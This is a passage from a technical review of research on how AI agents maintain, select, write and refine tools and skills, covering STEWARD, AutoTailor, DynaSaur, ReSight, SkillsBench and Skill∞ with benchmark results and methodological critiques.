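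This check covers only whether a tool of that name still exists, so a tool that keeps its name but changes its parameters would pass. STEWARD can correct a skill that uses such a tool by learning from successful runs on the new version's training tasks. It adds or revises individual skills without changing the rest of the library.

At the start of a task, STEWARD drafts a plan and gives the agent a few tools for each step, along with relevant skills. If the agent later finds something missing, it can search for up to five more tools at a time or ask the manager to investigate. The manager reads the definitions of possible replacements and recommends some, but it can't run them.

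Averaged over the six versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 39.04% of tasks with STEWARD and 36.36% with SkillOpt. From the second version on, the four other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens as STEWARD to maintain their skills. STEWARD also beat the best of them by an average of 4.04 percentage points on improvement discovery and 5.28 on degradation adaptation, both measured in calls.

Most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from keeping the skills up to date. GPT-5.5 completed 39.60% of tasks with the library frozen after the first version, compared with 40.81% when STEWARD kept updating it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 33.90% and 36.83%. For GPT-5.5, rebuilding the whole library for each version was no better than freezing it, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was only slightly better. In another test, letting the agent search for tools during the task raised its success rate by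 8.65 points, while searching only for skills did little. The skills mattered more for efficiency. Adding skill search to tool search raised the degradation adaptation rate by 11.41 points.

An old skill library loses some of its value as the catalogue changes, but far from all of it, at least when the agent can still find current tools. GPT-5.5 in Codex, without STEWARD's skill library, did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with STEWARD, although the two averages may not cover the same versions. STEWARD also needs practice tasks whose results software can check, and it needs them again after each update. A company would have to maintain a safe copy of its services for the agent to practise on. SkillsBench addresses whether skills are worth having when the tools stay the same.

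### AutoTailor: choosing tools by use

A catalogue can also be a poor fit because users want different things from it. *AutoTailor* (Cao, Szekeres and Faisal, 2026) tries to keep a small set of tools that matches what an agent's users ask for. A language model turned recordings of actions on Postmill, a discussion site similar to Reddit, into 1,283 tools, such as one for posting a comment. Removing duplicates and tools that did too much or too little left 215. A language model then guessed how often people would want each one, and using those guesses to filter the tools cut the set to 87.

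AutoTailor keeps adjusting the set while the agent works. It logs the tasks that the tools couldn't handle and groups similar ones. For each recurring gap, it adds up to five tools from the 215. It removes any tool that the agent hasn't used after 50 tasks. Once the agent has used a tool, AutoTailor never removes it, even if later tasks don't need it.

After this adjustment, 33 tools remained. Cao and colleagues tested each set with Claude Opus 4.8 on 106 tasks. In one condition, the agent could fall back on a second agent that operates the website by clicking and typing:

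| Tools loaded | Correct with fallback | Correct without fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | – |
| 1,283 | 88.0% | 60.4% |
| 215 | 83.5% | 59.9% |
| 87 | 87.3% | 50.2% |
| 33 | 90.6% | 60.1% |

With the fallback, the set of 33 tools used 57.8% fewer input tokens than the browser agent alone and finished 29.4% sooner. The gain in accuracy was about three tasks. Without the fallback, the 33 tools did as well as all 1,283, which suggests that most of the full set was redundant for these tasks.

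However, Cao and colleagues tested the frozen set on the same 106 tasks that AutoTailor had used to adjust it. The result shows that the method can fit a known workload, but not that the set would suit future requests, and Cao and colleagues say they assume stable demand. When demand is stable, a small set has an advantage over retrieval because the agent can see every tool at once and doesn't have to guess what to search for.

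### What Δτ-Bench leaves out

Δτ-Bench is in some respects easier than working with a real company's catalogue. Each version of the catalogue stays fixed throughout a task, so a tool never disappears between an agent's calls, as it could on a real MCP server. The benchmark's tools also all do what they were built to do, even when their descriptions are poor, whereas a public catalogue may contain malicious entries.

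The scoring is also lenient. A task counts as a success if the agent makes all the required database changes, even if it makes others. An agent that books the right artist and also cancels someone else's booking would pass. In ComplexMCP, Li and colleagues count unwanted changes as failures, which is closer to what an employer would want.

The simulated users could distort the scores in either direction. A model that follows a handbook may answer questions more clearly than a busy customer would, which would raise the agent's score. It may also end the conversation too early or withhold a detail, which would lower the score through no fault of the agent. Qiao and colleagues report no human baseline, so it's unclear how far 42.27% is below what a competent employee would score.

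Δτ-Bench's most important simplification is that every version keeps all the original capabilities, either directly or through some combination of tools. An agent is therefore always right to keep searching, and never has to decide that a task is impossible, as it would have to in FeasiGen's tests. In a real catalogue, the tool it needs may not exist, in which case an agent that can run code could write it.

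## DynaSaur: an agent that writes its own actions

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Adobe presented DynaSaur in November 2024. The agent writes its actions as Python functions and keeps them for later tasks. With GPT-4o, it beat comparable agents with fixed tools. But the tools people gave it at the start raised its score more than the functions it wrote, and it's unclear how much a stored library of functions helps today's much stronger models.

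### Earlier agents that wrote programs

Voyager (2023) plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. It writes programs to act in the game, runs them, and revises them based on errors and what happens in the game. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), Voyager also verifies its own results as it builds a library of programs, which it can reuse in new Minecraft worlds. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) recommends the same approach for research assistants. An assistant that works out how to read an unusual dataset could save the code and reuse it in a later session.

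In Large Language Models as Tool Makers, another system from 2023, a capable model writes a function from three examples of one type of problem, such as sorting words, and tests it on three more. A cheaper model then uses the function on the rest. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *DynaSaur* that this is easier than general work because the type of problem never changes.

Two systems from 2024 came closer to a general agent. CodeAct had a model act by writing Python code for an interpreter to run, instead of naming a tool from a list. LearnAct had a model write its actions as Python functions and revise them after failed practice tasks. DynaSaur combines acting in code with a growing library of actions. Its main test was GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files, reasoning, and interpreting video and audio.

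### How a function becomes an action

DynaSaur's action set has two parts. $\mathcal A^u$ contains the tools that people wrote, and $\mathcal A^g$ contains the functions that the agent has written. At step $t$, the model sees the task, the tools in $\mathcal A^u$ and a record of its earlier reasoning, actions and results. It then writes a piece of Python code $a_t$, which can call existing functions or define new ones. If the code runs successfully, the new functions join the library:

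$$\mathcal A^g_t=\mathcal A^g_{t-1}\cup f(a_t),$$

where $f(a_t)$ is the set of functions that $a_t$ defines. If the code fails, the agent gets the error message and can try something else, up to a limit of 20 steps per task.

The office agent with the unreadable invoice might write this:

```
def read_odt(path):
    """Return the text of an OpenDocument (.odt) file."""
    import re, zipfile
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
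        xml = z.read("content.xml").decode("utf-8")
    return re.sub(r"<[^>]+>", " ", xml)
```

The line in triple quotation marks is the docstring, a short description of what the function does. DynaSaur leaves its own functions out of the prompt and relies on tool retrieval to find them. The agent can search for "read an OpenDocument file", for example, and the retrieval tool compares the query's embedding $q$ with each docstring's embedding $d$ by cosine similarity,

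$$\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

and returns the ten closest functions. When another .odt invoice arrives next month, the agent can find `read_odt` instead of writing it again, provided that it thinks to search.

A function can run successfully and still be wrong. If the office agent wrote a function that returned the first number in an invoice instead of the total, the code would run without an error, and DynaSaur would keep it. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against deploying the system as it stands, because it can run any Python code at all. They suggest isolating it, limiting its network access and filtering each function before use. (The misevolution experiments test how often agents write unsafe tools.)

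### Results on GAIA

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. DynaSaur first built its library on the 165 validation tasks. The library then stayed frozen while the agent worked on about 300 test tasks, so that no test result depended on another.

The main comparison was with two agents whose tools were fixed, Sibyl and one from Hugging Face. It was unclear which version of GPT-4o had produced their published scores, so Nguyen and colleagues ran both again with the same models as DynaSaur:

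| Agent | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.65% | 9.30% |
| Sibyl | 15.61% | 26.58% |
| Hugging Face agent | 22.67% | 29.00% |
| DynaSaur | 26.91% | 38.21% |

With GPT-4o, DynaSaur solves about 28 more tasks than the Hugging Face agent. That lead is about half as large against the Hugging Face agent's published score of 33.33%.

The weaker model, GPT-4o mini, gained less. With it, DynaSaur led by 4.2 points overall but did no better than the Hugging Face agent on the hardest tasks (8.16% against 8.33%). A model presumably has to be fairly good at programming to benefit much from writing its own actions.

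DynaSaur also scored higher on four sets of mathematics and science questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 31.71% right, compared with 20% for the Hugging Face agent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Hugging Face agent did worse than GPT-4o alone (38% against 48%), while DynaSaur reached 54%.

### The starting tools mattered most

Two agents can differ in their prompts and in many other ways, so the comparison with the Hugging Face agent doesn't isolate the effect of writing functions. An ablation, in which the experimenters remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, does this better. Nguyen and colleagues built a library on 200 test tasks and then ran five versions of DynaSaur on the validation tasks, all with GPT-4o:

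| Version | Hardest level | All levels | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting tools only | 11.54% | 35.15% | 58 |
| Starting tools and function writing | 15.38% | 38.79% | 64 |
| Starting tools, function writing and stored functions | 26.92% | 41.82% | 69 |
| Function writing only | 7.69% | 21.82% | 36 |
| Function writing and stored functions | 7.69% | 23.03% | 38 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the total of 165 tasks. Function writing added six solved tasks, and the stored functions added another five. Three of those five were among the 26 hardest tasks, a large proportional gain for that group. The experiments ran at a temperature of 0.5, at which a model's answers vary between runs, so differences this small could partly be luck.

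Without its starting tools, DynaSaur solved 31 fewer tasks, a loss nearly three times as large as the combined gain from writing and storing functions. These tools came from AutoGen, a Microsoft project, and included a web browser, a converter that turns many file types into readable text, and a tool for answering questions about images. DynaSaur was allowed to write replacements, but GPT-4o evidently couldn't write good enough ones. The image tool would be especially hard to replace, because it presumably relies on a second model that can't be reproduced in a few lines of Python.

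In 2024, giving an agent of this kind a good browser was therefore more useful than giving it a mechanism for writing functions. A model much better at programming might narrow the gap by writing better tools, but it would still have trouble with tasks that depend on a service it can't reach.

### When writing functions rescued a task

In one case study, the agent had to follow a path across a map in an Excel file and give the colour of the cell it reached after the eleventh turn. The file converter returned the cells' contents but not their colours. The version that couldn't write functions kept calling the converter until it ran out of steps. The full version started with the same call, then opened the file with openpyxl, a Python library that can read cell colours, and wrote a function to follow the path.

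Nguyen and colleagues collected the tasks that the agent solved when it could write functions but failed when it could not, and sorted the failures by cause. Insufficient tools accounted for 61.91% of them. They report 22 such tasks, but the reported shares of 61.91%, 9.52% and 28.57% fit 13, 2 and 6 tasks out of 21. The final version of the paper, from September 2025, has the same mismatch.

The 62% figure covers only the fixed agent's failures that function writing later fixed, so the analysis was likely to find a lack of tools among the causes. The fixed agent failed 107 of the 165 validation tasks, and the 13 failures attributed to missing tools are about 12% of those.

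In the ablation, function writing produced a net gain of six tasks, or eleven with the stored functions included. If the failure analysis used the same runs, the agent that newly solved 21 or 22 tasks must also have failed between 10 and 16 that the fixed agent had solved. Some of these losses are probably due to random variation, in which case some of the gains are too.

### Do the stored functions get used again?

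To find out whether a library helps with unseen tasks, Nguyen and colleagues measured what they call action coverage. For a successful run of $T$ steps, this is the share of steps that use actions already in the set $\mathcal A$:

$$C=\frac{\lvert\{t:a_t\in\mathcal A\}\rvert}{T}.$$

An agent that solves a task in five steps and has to write one new function has a coverage of 80%. (The paper's printed formula would give every failed run a coverage of 100%, which can't be what it means.)

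As the library grew, coverage rose on both GAIA and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but rose more on MATH. The browser and the file converter already suited GAIA's tasks but were of little use for mathematics, so the agent relied more on its own functions there. Stored functions help most where the starting tools are a poor match for the work, which fits the ablation.

The agent wrote 80 functions during the 165 validation tasks and another 94 during the 300 test tasks. About a quarter of the first 80 extract information from data or files, slightly fewer do calculations, and the rest search, check conditions or do miscellaneous jobs such as converting files. Most were simple. The functions' average cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, was 3.06, compared with 3.72 for functions that people wrote. Simple functions are less likely to contain errors,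 but a capable model can write them again in seconds.

The survey of agent distillation describes two ways a stored function can fail to be useful. If the agent hard-codes one answer, the function works only for the original task. If the function is too general, the caller has to repeat most of the original reasoning. `read_odt` avoids the first problem by taking any file path, but the caller still has to find the invoice total in the text it returns.

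### Newer models write better tools

Later agents score much higher than DynaSaur on GAIA. Alita, from 2025, starts with very few tools and uses open-source code to build others as MCP servers, which it can refine and reuse. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita scores 75.15% with one attempt per task. That would be 124 of the 165 validation tasks, compared with 69 for the best version of DynaSaur.

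The difference doesn't measure the value of Alita's way of building tools, because Alita came out after better models had become available. GAIA also provides the answers to its validation tasks, so newer models' training data may have included some of them. Alita's score is probably no longer the record, since models have improved a great deal since 2025.

Software repair is a more direct test of what a capable programming model gains from making tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that starts with only a shell and writes more tools as it works on a problem. The agent solved 75.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 45.8% of those in the related SWE-bench Pro. In the paper's ablations, making tools raised the share of issues solved, with little overhead.

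This is better evidence for tool creation than DynaSaur's ablation, where the agent that couldn't write functions had no good way to run its own code. An agent with a shell can already do anything its new tools do, so the gain must come from doing it more reliably or in fewer steps. Some of the tools were general utilities, and others were specific to the issue. The paper also reports better results with stronger models, though stronger models would solve more issues anyway. Because the agent makes its tools while working on an issue, the result is stronger evidence for writing tools than for storing them.

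### ReSight: one agent builds, another works

In DynaSaur, the same agent does the task and writes the tools, which can use up its 20 steps. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs for a robot that records images while moving around a building and later has to answer questions about what it saw. The relevant images are in the robot's memory, but it may lack a way to get the answer from them. For example, it may have a picture of every door in a corridor but no tool for reading the room numbers.

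An execution agent answers ordinary questions with a list of approved tools and a limited number of steps. A coding agent works on the same images with a larger budget, and can write programs and download other models. New tools pass from the coding agent to the execution agent in three stages:

- **Explore:** the coding agent answers all the questions about a set of recordings, and keeps its programs and notes.
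- **Distill:** it compares what it did with the execution agent's tools, looks for signs of difficulty such as repeated identical calls, and turns the missing operations into functions with defined inputs and outputs.
- **Mount:** the software adds the functions to the execution agent's list, along with short written advice on when to use them. (SkillsBench tests written advice of this kind on its own.)

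The coding agent never has access to the correct answers, so it can't directly identify which of the execution agent's answers are wrong. But it can look for questions on which the two agents disagree.

In one example, the robot was given a photo of a phone booth and had to count the booths in an office. Searching by text failed, so the coding agent wrote a program that searched by photo and found two booths. Repeated visits to the same booth confused the execution agent when it tried the new tool. The coding agent then changed the tool to merge sightings by place and time, and a single call returned both booths with supporting pictures.

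The main test of new tools used FindingDory, a benchmark of questions about activity in simulated homes. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the execution agent throughout, with at most 15 rounds of decisions per question:

| System | Episodes used to build the tools | New episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Execution agent before new tools | 38.3% | 37.5% |
| With tools built without exploration | – | 46.4% |
| With tools built after exploration | 63.8% | 65.8% |
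| Coding agent alone (Claude Opus 5) | 62.4% | – |

The results on new episodes matter more, because the coding agent had already worked on the questions in the first column. It hadn't seen the 597 questions from the new episodes, and the gain there was just as large. Most of that gain came from questions about the order and timing of events and questions with several goals.

Exploration also mattered. Without it, the coding agent had only the execution agent's records, and it built a tool that detected events from pauses in the robot's movement. The robot pauses after putting something down but not always when picking something up, so the tool miscounted in three of ten episodes.

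On a real robot, the success rate rose from 12 out of 30 runs to 30 out of 30. Half of those runs repeated the three tasks the coding agent had used to develop the tools. On the three new tasks, the success rate rose from 9 out of 15 to 15 out of 15, which is still impressive, though the sample is small. One of the new tasks, on a different floor, was to find the length of the robot's patrol, and the execution agent went from no successes in five runs to succeeding in all five.

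New tools may also worsen performance on some tasks. On OC-NaVQA, a set of questions about recordings from a campus, the average error in locating objects fell from 33.10 to 24.72 metres, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. The drop in accuracy is small enough that it may be due to chance.

A month later, AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team used the same three stages in a larger robot framework, described in *Learning to Live* (2026). The paper's tool-building results all come from the original ReSight experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation.

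### Is a stored library necessary?

A strong model with a shell may not need any of these systems, since it can write whatever it needs and throw it away afterwards. *Is Bash All You Need?* supports this objection, since its agents did not detectably improve when they could keep tools they had written. DynaSaur's stored functions also contributed little. In ReSight, the coding agent alone scored 62.4% on FindingDory, almost the same as the 63.8% that the execution agent reached with its new tools. On the campus questions the coding agent did considerably better, with 95.5% of yes-or-no answers correct.

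However, the coding agent used a different model and a larger budget. Che and colleagues include it only as a reference point, and they didn't test whether it would also benefit from a library. The comparison still shows that a library can bring an agent with a short list of tools and a tight budget up to about the same accuracy as an agent that can program freely, at least on one benchmark.

Cost is the best argument for storing tools. On the new FindingDory episodes, the execution agent used an average of 128,800 tokens per question before it got the new tools and 39,400 afterwards. If building the tools takes $B$ tokens, and all tokens cost the same, the library pays for itself after

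$$n=\frac{B}{128{,}800-39{,}400}=\frac{B}{89{,}400}$$

questions. With a made-up building cost of 50 million tokens, that is about 560 questions. A company that gets similar questions every day would reach this quickly. For an agent that rarely sees the same kind of task twice, the library might never pay for itself. The saving isn't guaranteed either. On two of the three new tasks for the real robot, the execution agent used slightly more tokens with the new tools than without them.

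A library also allows tighter control. ReSight's execution agent doesn't need a shell for routine questions, so an organisation could inspect each new function before adding it and keep the agent's capability set closed in the meantime. It couldn't do the same with agents that write throwaway code, because the code is new every time.

But someone has to maintain the library. A function that calls an outside service can stop working when the service changes, just as the stored skills in Δτ-Bench went out of date when the catalogue changed. An agent that writes its code from scratch each time can read the current documentation. DynaSaur's tests don't cover this problem, because its library stayed frozen only during the evaluation.

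## SkillsBench: written procedures from people and from models

DynaSaur stores code, but a lot of working knowledge is procedural, such as which figure to copy from an invoice or which statistical method an agency expects. A skill gives an agent this knowledge as written instructions. SkillsBench, a benchmark from February 2026, compares agents with no skill, a skill curated by people, or a skill the model wrote for itself. Compared with having no skill, curated skills helped a great deal, while self-written ones made agents less successful. In later experiments, much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to find skills themselves. However, models wrote some very good skills when they could test them before using them.

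### What a skill file contains

A skill for the office agent might look like this (the example is made up and assumes that the agent can run scripts):

```
---
name: supplier-invoices
description: Enter supplier invoices (PDF or .odt) in the monthly
  spreadsheet. Use for any task that involves invoice totals.
---
1. Copy the figure labelled "Amount due", which includes tax.
2. For .odt files, run scripts/read_odt.py to get the text.
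3. Enter credit notes as negative amounts.
4. Check that there is one new row per file. If a file is
   unreadable, name it in the email.
```

The agent has to decide whether to load the numbered instructions based only on the skill's name and description. If the description is vague, such as "helps with documents", the agent might never load the instructions, however good they are. Harnesses load skills in different ways. In Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, the model has to call a tool named `activate_skill`.

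Rule 3 may be the most valuable line in this file. A strong model could work out how to read an .odt file, but it couldn't infer from general knowledge how this office records credit notes.

### The same tasks with and without skills

The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each agent works in an isolated container, and the task instructions never mention a skill. In the curated condition, the experimenters put the skills in the folder where the harness normally looks for them.

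A program then runs fixed tests on the agent's output, and the agent passes only if every test succeeds. One agent had to find the distance between an earthquake and the nearest plate boundary. It identified the right earthquake and used the right formula, but chose the wrong point on the boundary and got 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km. It therefore failed the task, although it passed seven of the eight tests.

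Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. SkillsBench also reports a normalised gain,

$$g=\frac{p_{\text{skill}}-p_{\text{none}}}{1-p_{\text{none}}},$$

which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. The average was 25.5%, so the skills removed about a quarter of the failures.

GLM 5.1 gained the most, 25.7 percentage points. With skills, it passed 58.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without skills in the same harness. A good procedure can therefore make up for some difference in ability. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, perhaps because it had trouble following the procedures.

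The harness affected how much the skills helped. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. With skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. SkillsBench reports that agents in some harnesses often acknowledge a skill and then carry on without using it.

These gains were measured under favourable conditions. For the first version, the developers accepted 86 of 322 submitted tasks and required each task to be significantly easier with skills. They also chose skills from the top quarter on a quality scale. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. SkillsBench is therefore better at showing what good skills can do for tasks that need them than at predicting what a typical skill will do for a typical task.

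### What the helpful skills contain

The largest gains came from skills that supplied a specific fact or method the model lacked. In one task, the agent had to use river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill gave the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. In another task, a skill with instructions on where to find hedge funds' regulatory filings and how to compare them raised the pass rate from zero to 68.5%.

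In the first version of SkillsBench, skills improved results by 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. The benchmark's developers suggest this is because models' training data contains plenty of software procedures and far fewer clinical ones.

They also examined the ten tasks with the largest gains. Many of the skills included a working script with sensible default settings, or named the right data source and warned of its quirks. Some specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the tests would check. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that such skills can amount to a solution guide. In their example, the agent must find the days when rivers flooded. One skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the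 days.

This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how well agents apply general knowledge, but many workplace procedures are just as specific. Instructions for a monthly report normally name the data source and the required format, and an agent that follows them is doing what its employer wants. However, procedures this specific require somebody to have done the task before.

The evidence on what makes a skill harmful is weaker. The developers describe three patterns: a skill may recommend an unnecessarily heavy method, displace a better approach that the model would have chosen itself, or require a tool that the agent can't debug. These patterns are plausible, but pass rates on the tasks they cite fell by only 1.9 to 7.4 points. Each task has 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three runs each), so these drops amount to one to four runs and could easily be chance.

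The advice to keep skills short is also uncertain. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, compared with 14.5 to 21.5 for the other groups, but there were only five such tasks. The groups also contain different tasks, and a difficult task may need a longer explanation. The second-shortest group has the largest gain in the current version, but in the first version it gained less than the shortest and second-longest groups. The test settings may also put long skills at a disadvantage, because the software drops the oldest text once the context exceeds 8,000 tokens.

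### Skills that models wrote for themselves

SkillsBench tested self-written skills with three models, each in its own company's harness:

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In SkillsBench, curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. For each self-written skill, a creator wrote the skill under an instruction not to solve the task directly, and a solver then attempted the task. The creator worked in a separate, earlier session in Codex and Gemini CLI, but shared a single trial with the solver in Claude Code.

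The developers examined a few runs to find out what went wrong. In a task that required the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill listed the coordinates as being in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The solver ran the script without checking it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres.

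Ten days after these runs, the developers changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, so the task had evidently been ambiguous. The curated skill supplied the interpretation that the test originally required, which a model writing a skill on its own had no way to discover.

In Claude Code, writing the skill could also use up the time for the task. One creator produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but saved it only in a temporary folder because the creator was not supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the solver produced anything.

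The most striking success of a self-written skill was on a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting. The creator had worked in the task's environment, and its skill listed the faulty components and the elements the tests would check. With it, the solver passed every time, while agents with the curated skill always failed. But the self-written skill gave answers specific to that page and would be of little use for another.

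In Codex and Gemini CLI, the most common problem was that the solver ignored the skill. In 10 of 12 runs that the developers examined, the solver never listed, read or mentioned it. This makes it harder to explain why these agents scored more than 11 points lower than agents with no skill. An unread skill can't mislead the solver, and a creator in a separate session can't use up the solver's time, so the two groups should have scored about the same.

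The examined runs may be unrepresentative, since the developers chose them for their extreme results. The score also uses a fixed total of 87 tasks, so runs that never received a valid score may have counted as failures. The table is good evidence that models gained nothing from writing their own skills in this set-up, but weaker evidence that the contents of those skills lowered the scores.

### Why the first version had different figures

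The first version of SkillsBench reported that curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written skills lowered them by 1.3. The average gain from curated skills has hardly changed, from 16.2 points over seven combinations of model and harness to 16.6 over the current 18. The range of 18.2 to 24.8 covers only the three combinations also tested with self-written skills.

The figure for self-written skills and the experiment behind it have both changed a lot. The first version used 84 tasks and older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent had to analyse the task, write one to five skills and then solve the task, all in one session, so it already had the skills in its context and didn't need to discover them. In this condition only, runs that broke down with certain errors also got up to three retries.

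The developers changed these things together, so it isn't possible to tell from their results which one mattered most. In a later test, a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, also wrote its skills just before using them, and its pass rate fell by only 2.6 points, from 45.5% to 42.9%. Separating the creator from the solver may therefore explain much of the larger loss, although Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points even when it wrote and used its skills in the same trial.

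### When agents have to find their own skills

In practice, nobody may have placed the right skill in the agent's folder. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 real skills from public repositories and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks while making the conditions gradually more realistic:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
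| Curated, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated ones | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated ones | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Opus 4.6, the benefit of skills falls from 20 points to three. A surprisingly large part of this loss occurs before the agent has to search for skills. When Opus could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49% of runs. When the experimenters added irrelevant skills, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate fell to 43.5%.

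Loading isn't the only difficulty, though. Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Opus, and instructing it to load them all made no real difference to its pass rate. It presumably had trouble applying what it had read.

Agents that have to search for skills can miss the relevant ones, as they did with the tool catalogue in Δτ-Bench. A search using the task description as the query returned 47.0% of the curated skills in the top five results. An agent that could try several queries and inspect the results included 65.5% in its shortlist.

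Without curated skills in the collection, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. But each result covers about 250 runs, so the two falls correspond to roughly five runs and two runs. The three-point gain that Opus kept is also small enough to be chance. The safer conclusion is that general-purpose skills from public collections made little difference to these tasks in either direction. (Some public skills are also malicious.)

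Agents could recover some of the lost benefit by rewriting the skills they retrieved. The agent reads the retrieved skills, attempts the task, judges its own attempt without seeing the tests, and writes a new set of skills for a fresh attempt. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Opus's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Opus did not improve when the curated skills were absent.

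The method also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose designers did not have skills in mind. Opus passed 57.7% of those tasks without skills, 61.4% with retrieved ones and 65.5% after rewriting them. Some of the gain from rewriting may come from Opus having already attempted the task once. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies useful information in the retrieved skills but can't supply information they lack. Rewriting mostly helped where a language model had rated the retrieved skills higher, which supports this conclusion.

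### How Skill∞ improves a skill

An agent can get missing information by trying tasks and seeing which tests fail, as well as from existing skills. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to develop a separate skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. Its optimiser is an agent that uses the same model as the agent that will do the tasks.

The optimiser starts with a nearly empty skill and has the working agent try some training tasks with it. It reads the record of each run to find out what went wrong, then writes one or two revised skills. For each revision, it must predict the effect and state a result that would prove the prediction wrong. The software scores the revisions on validation tasks. A reviewer that can't see the optimiser's reasoning rejects any revision that changes nothing of substance, is unusable or never gets loaded. The optimiser then chooses which version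 to develop further, with at most four revisions per skill.

In one task, the agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the starting skill, it failed every test run. The training record showed that the individual pieces were correct but one combined part was wrong, because the agent had assigned pieces to the wrong groups and ignored some of their positions. The optimiser added an export script and a short explanation of the rules for grouping and positioning pieces. It also rewrote the skill's description so that the agent would recognise when to load it. The agent then passed all five test runs.

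The optimiser's own procedure is also a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the meta-skill, and it can revise that too. If $m$ is a version of the meta-skill and $q$ is a practice problem in improving a skill, the reward is

$$g(m,q)=S\big(s_q^{\star}(m)\big)-S\big(s_q^{0}\big),$$

where $s_q^0$ is the starting skill, $s_q^{\star}(m)$ is the improved one and $S$ is the average score on the evaluation tasks. A meta-skill's score is its average reward over practice problems from several domains.

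The main change was a stricter rule about ties. The original meta-skill often accepted a revision that scored no better than its predecessor. The revised meta-skill accepts a tie only if the record shows progress on the failure the revision was meant to fix. It accepted 54% of tied revisions, compared with 83% for the original.

The results with GPT-6 Luna in Codex were:

| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
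| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent just before the task | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with the revised meta-skill | 60.7% |

Skill∞'s lead over the curated skills is about 18 passes in 415 runs. Skill∞ did much better in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%, on only five tasks), software engineering and media production, but the curated skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. The people who wrote the curated skills may have had knowledge of those fields that the optimiser couldn't get from failed tests.

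A breakdown by task supports the same conclusion. On tasks that the agent never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with curated skills, the pass rate was 58.5% with those skills and 29.2% with Skill∞. On tasks that it never solved either alone or with curated skills, the pass rate with Skill∞ was 30.5%. The sizes of these gaps mean little, because the first group is defined in a way that favours curated skills and the second in a way that favours Skill∞. Still, the optimiser evidently missed some procedures that people had supplied and found others that they hadn't.

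### What feedback the optimiser had

The optimiser could read almost everything about the training tasks, including their reference solutions and the source code of their tests. It chose between revisions using separate validation tasks, and the reported pass rates come from the 83 test tasks.

So the final test was separate, but Tao and colleagues don't explain how its tasks differ from the training tasks. The split comes from a dataset released with SkillEvolver. Because each skill targets a single test task, its training tasks are presumably similar to that task. If their checks are similar too, the optimiser can learn what the checks require, much as some people who wrote curated skills did. The result would then show that Skill∞ can master a recurring type of task, but not that its skills work on less similar tasks.

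The tasks used to revise the meta-skill may also overlap with those used to evaluate it. One of the practice problems, exporting a 3D scene, appears to be the same task that Tao and colleagues present as a success on SkillsBench. One task can't account for the whole 4.8-point gain from revising the meta-skill, but a cleaner experiment would have tested it only on tasks that played no part in its development.

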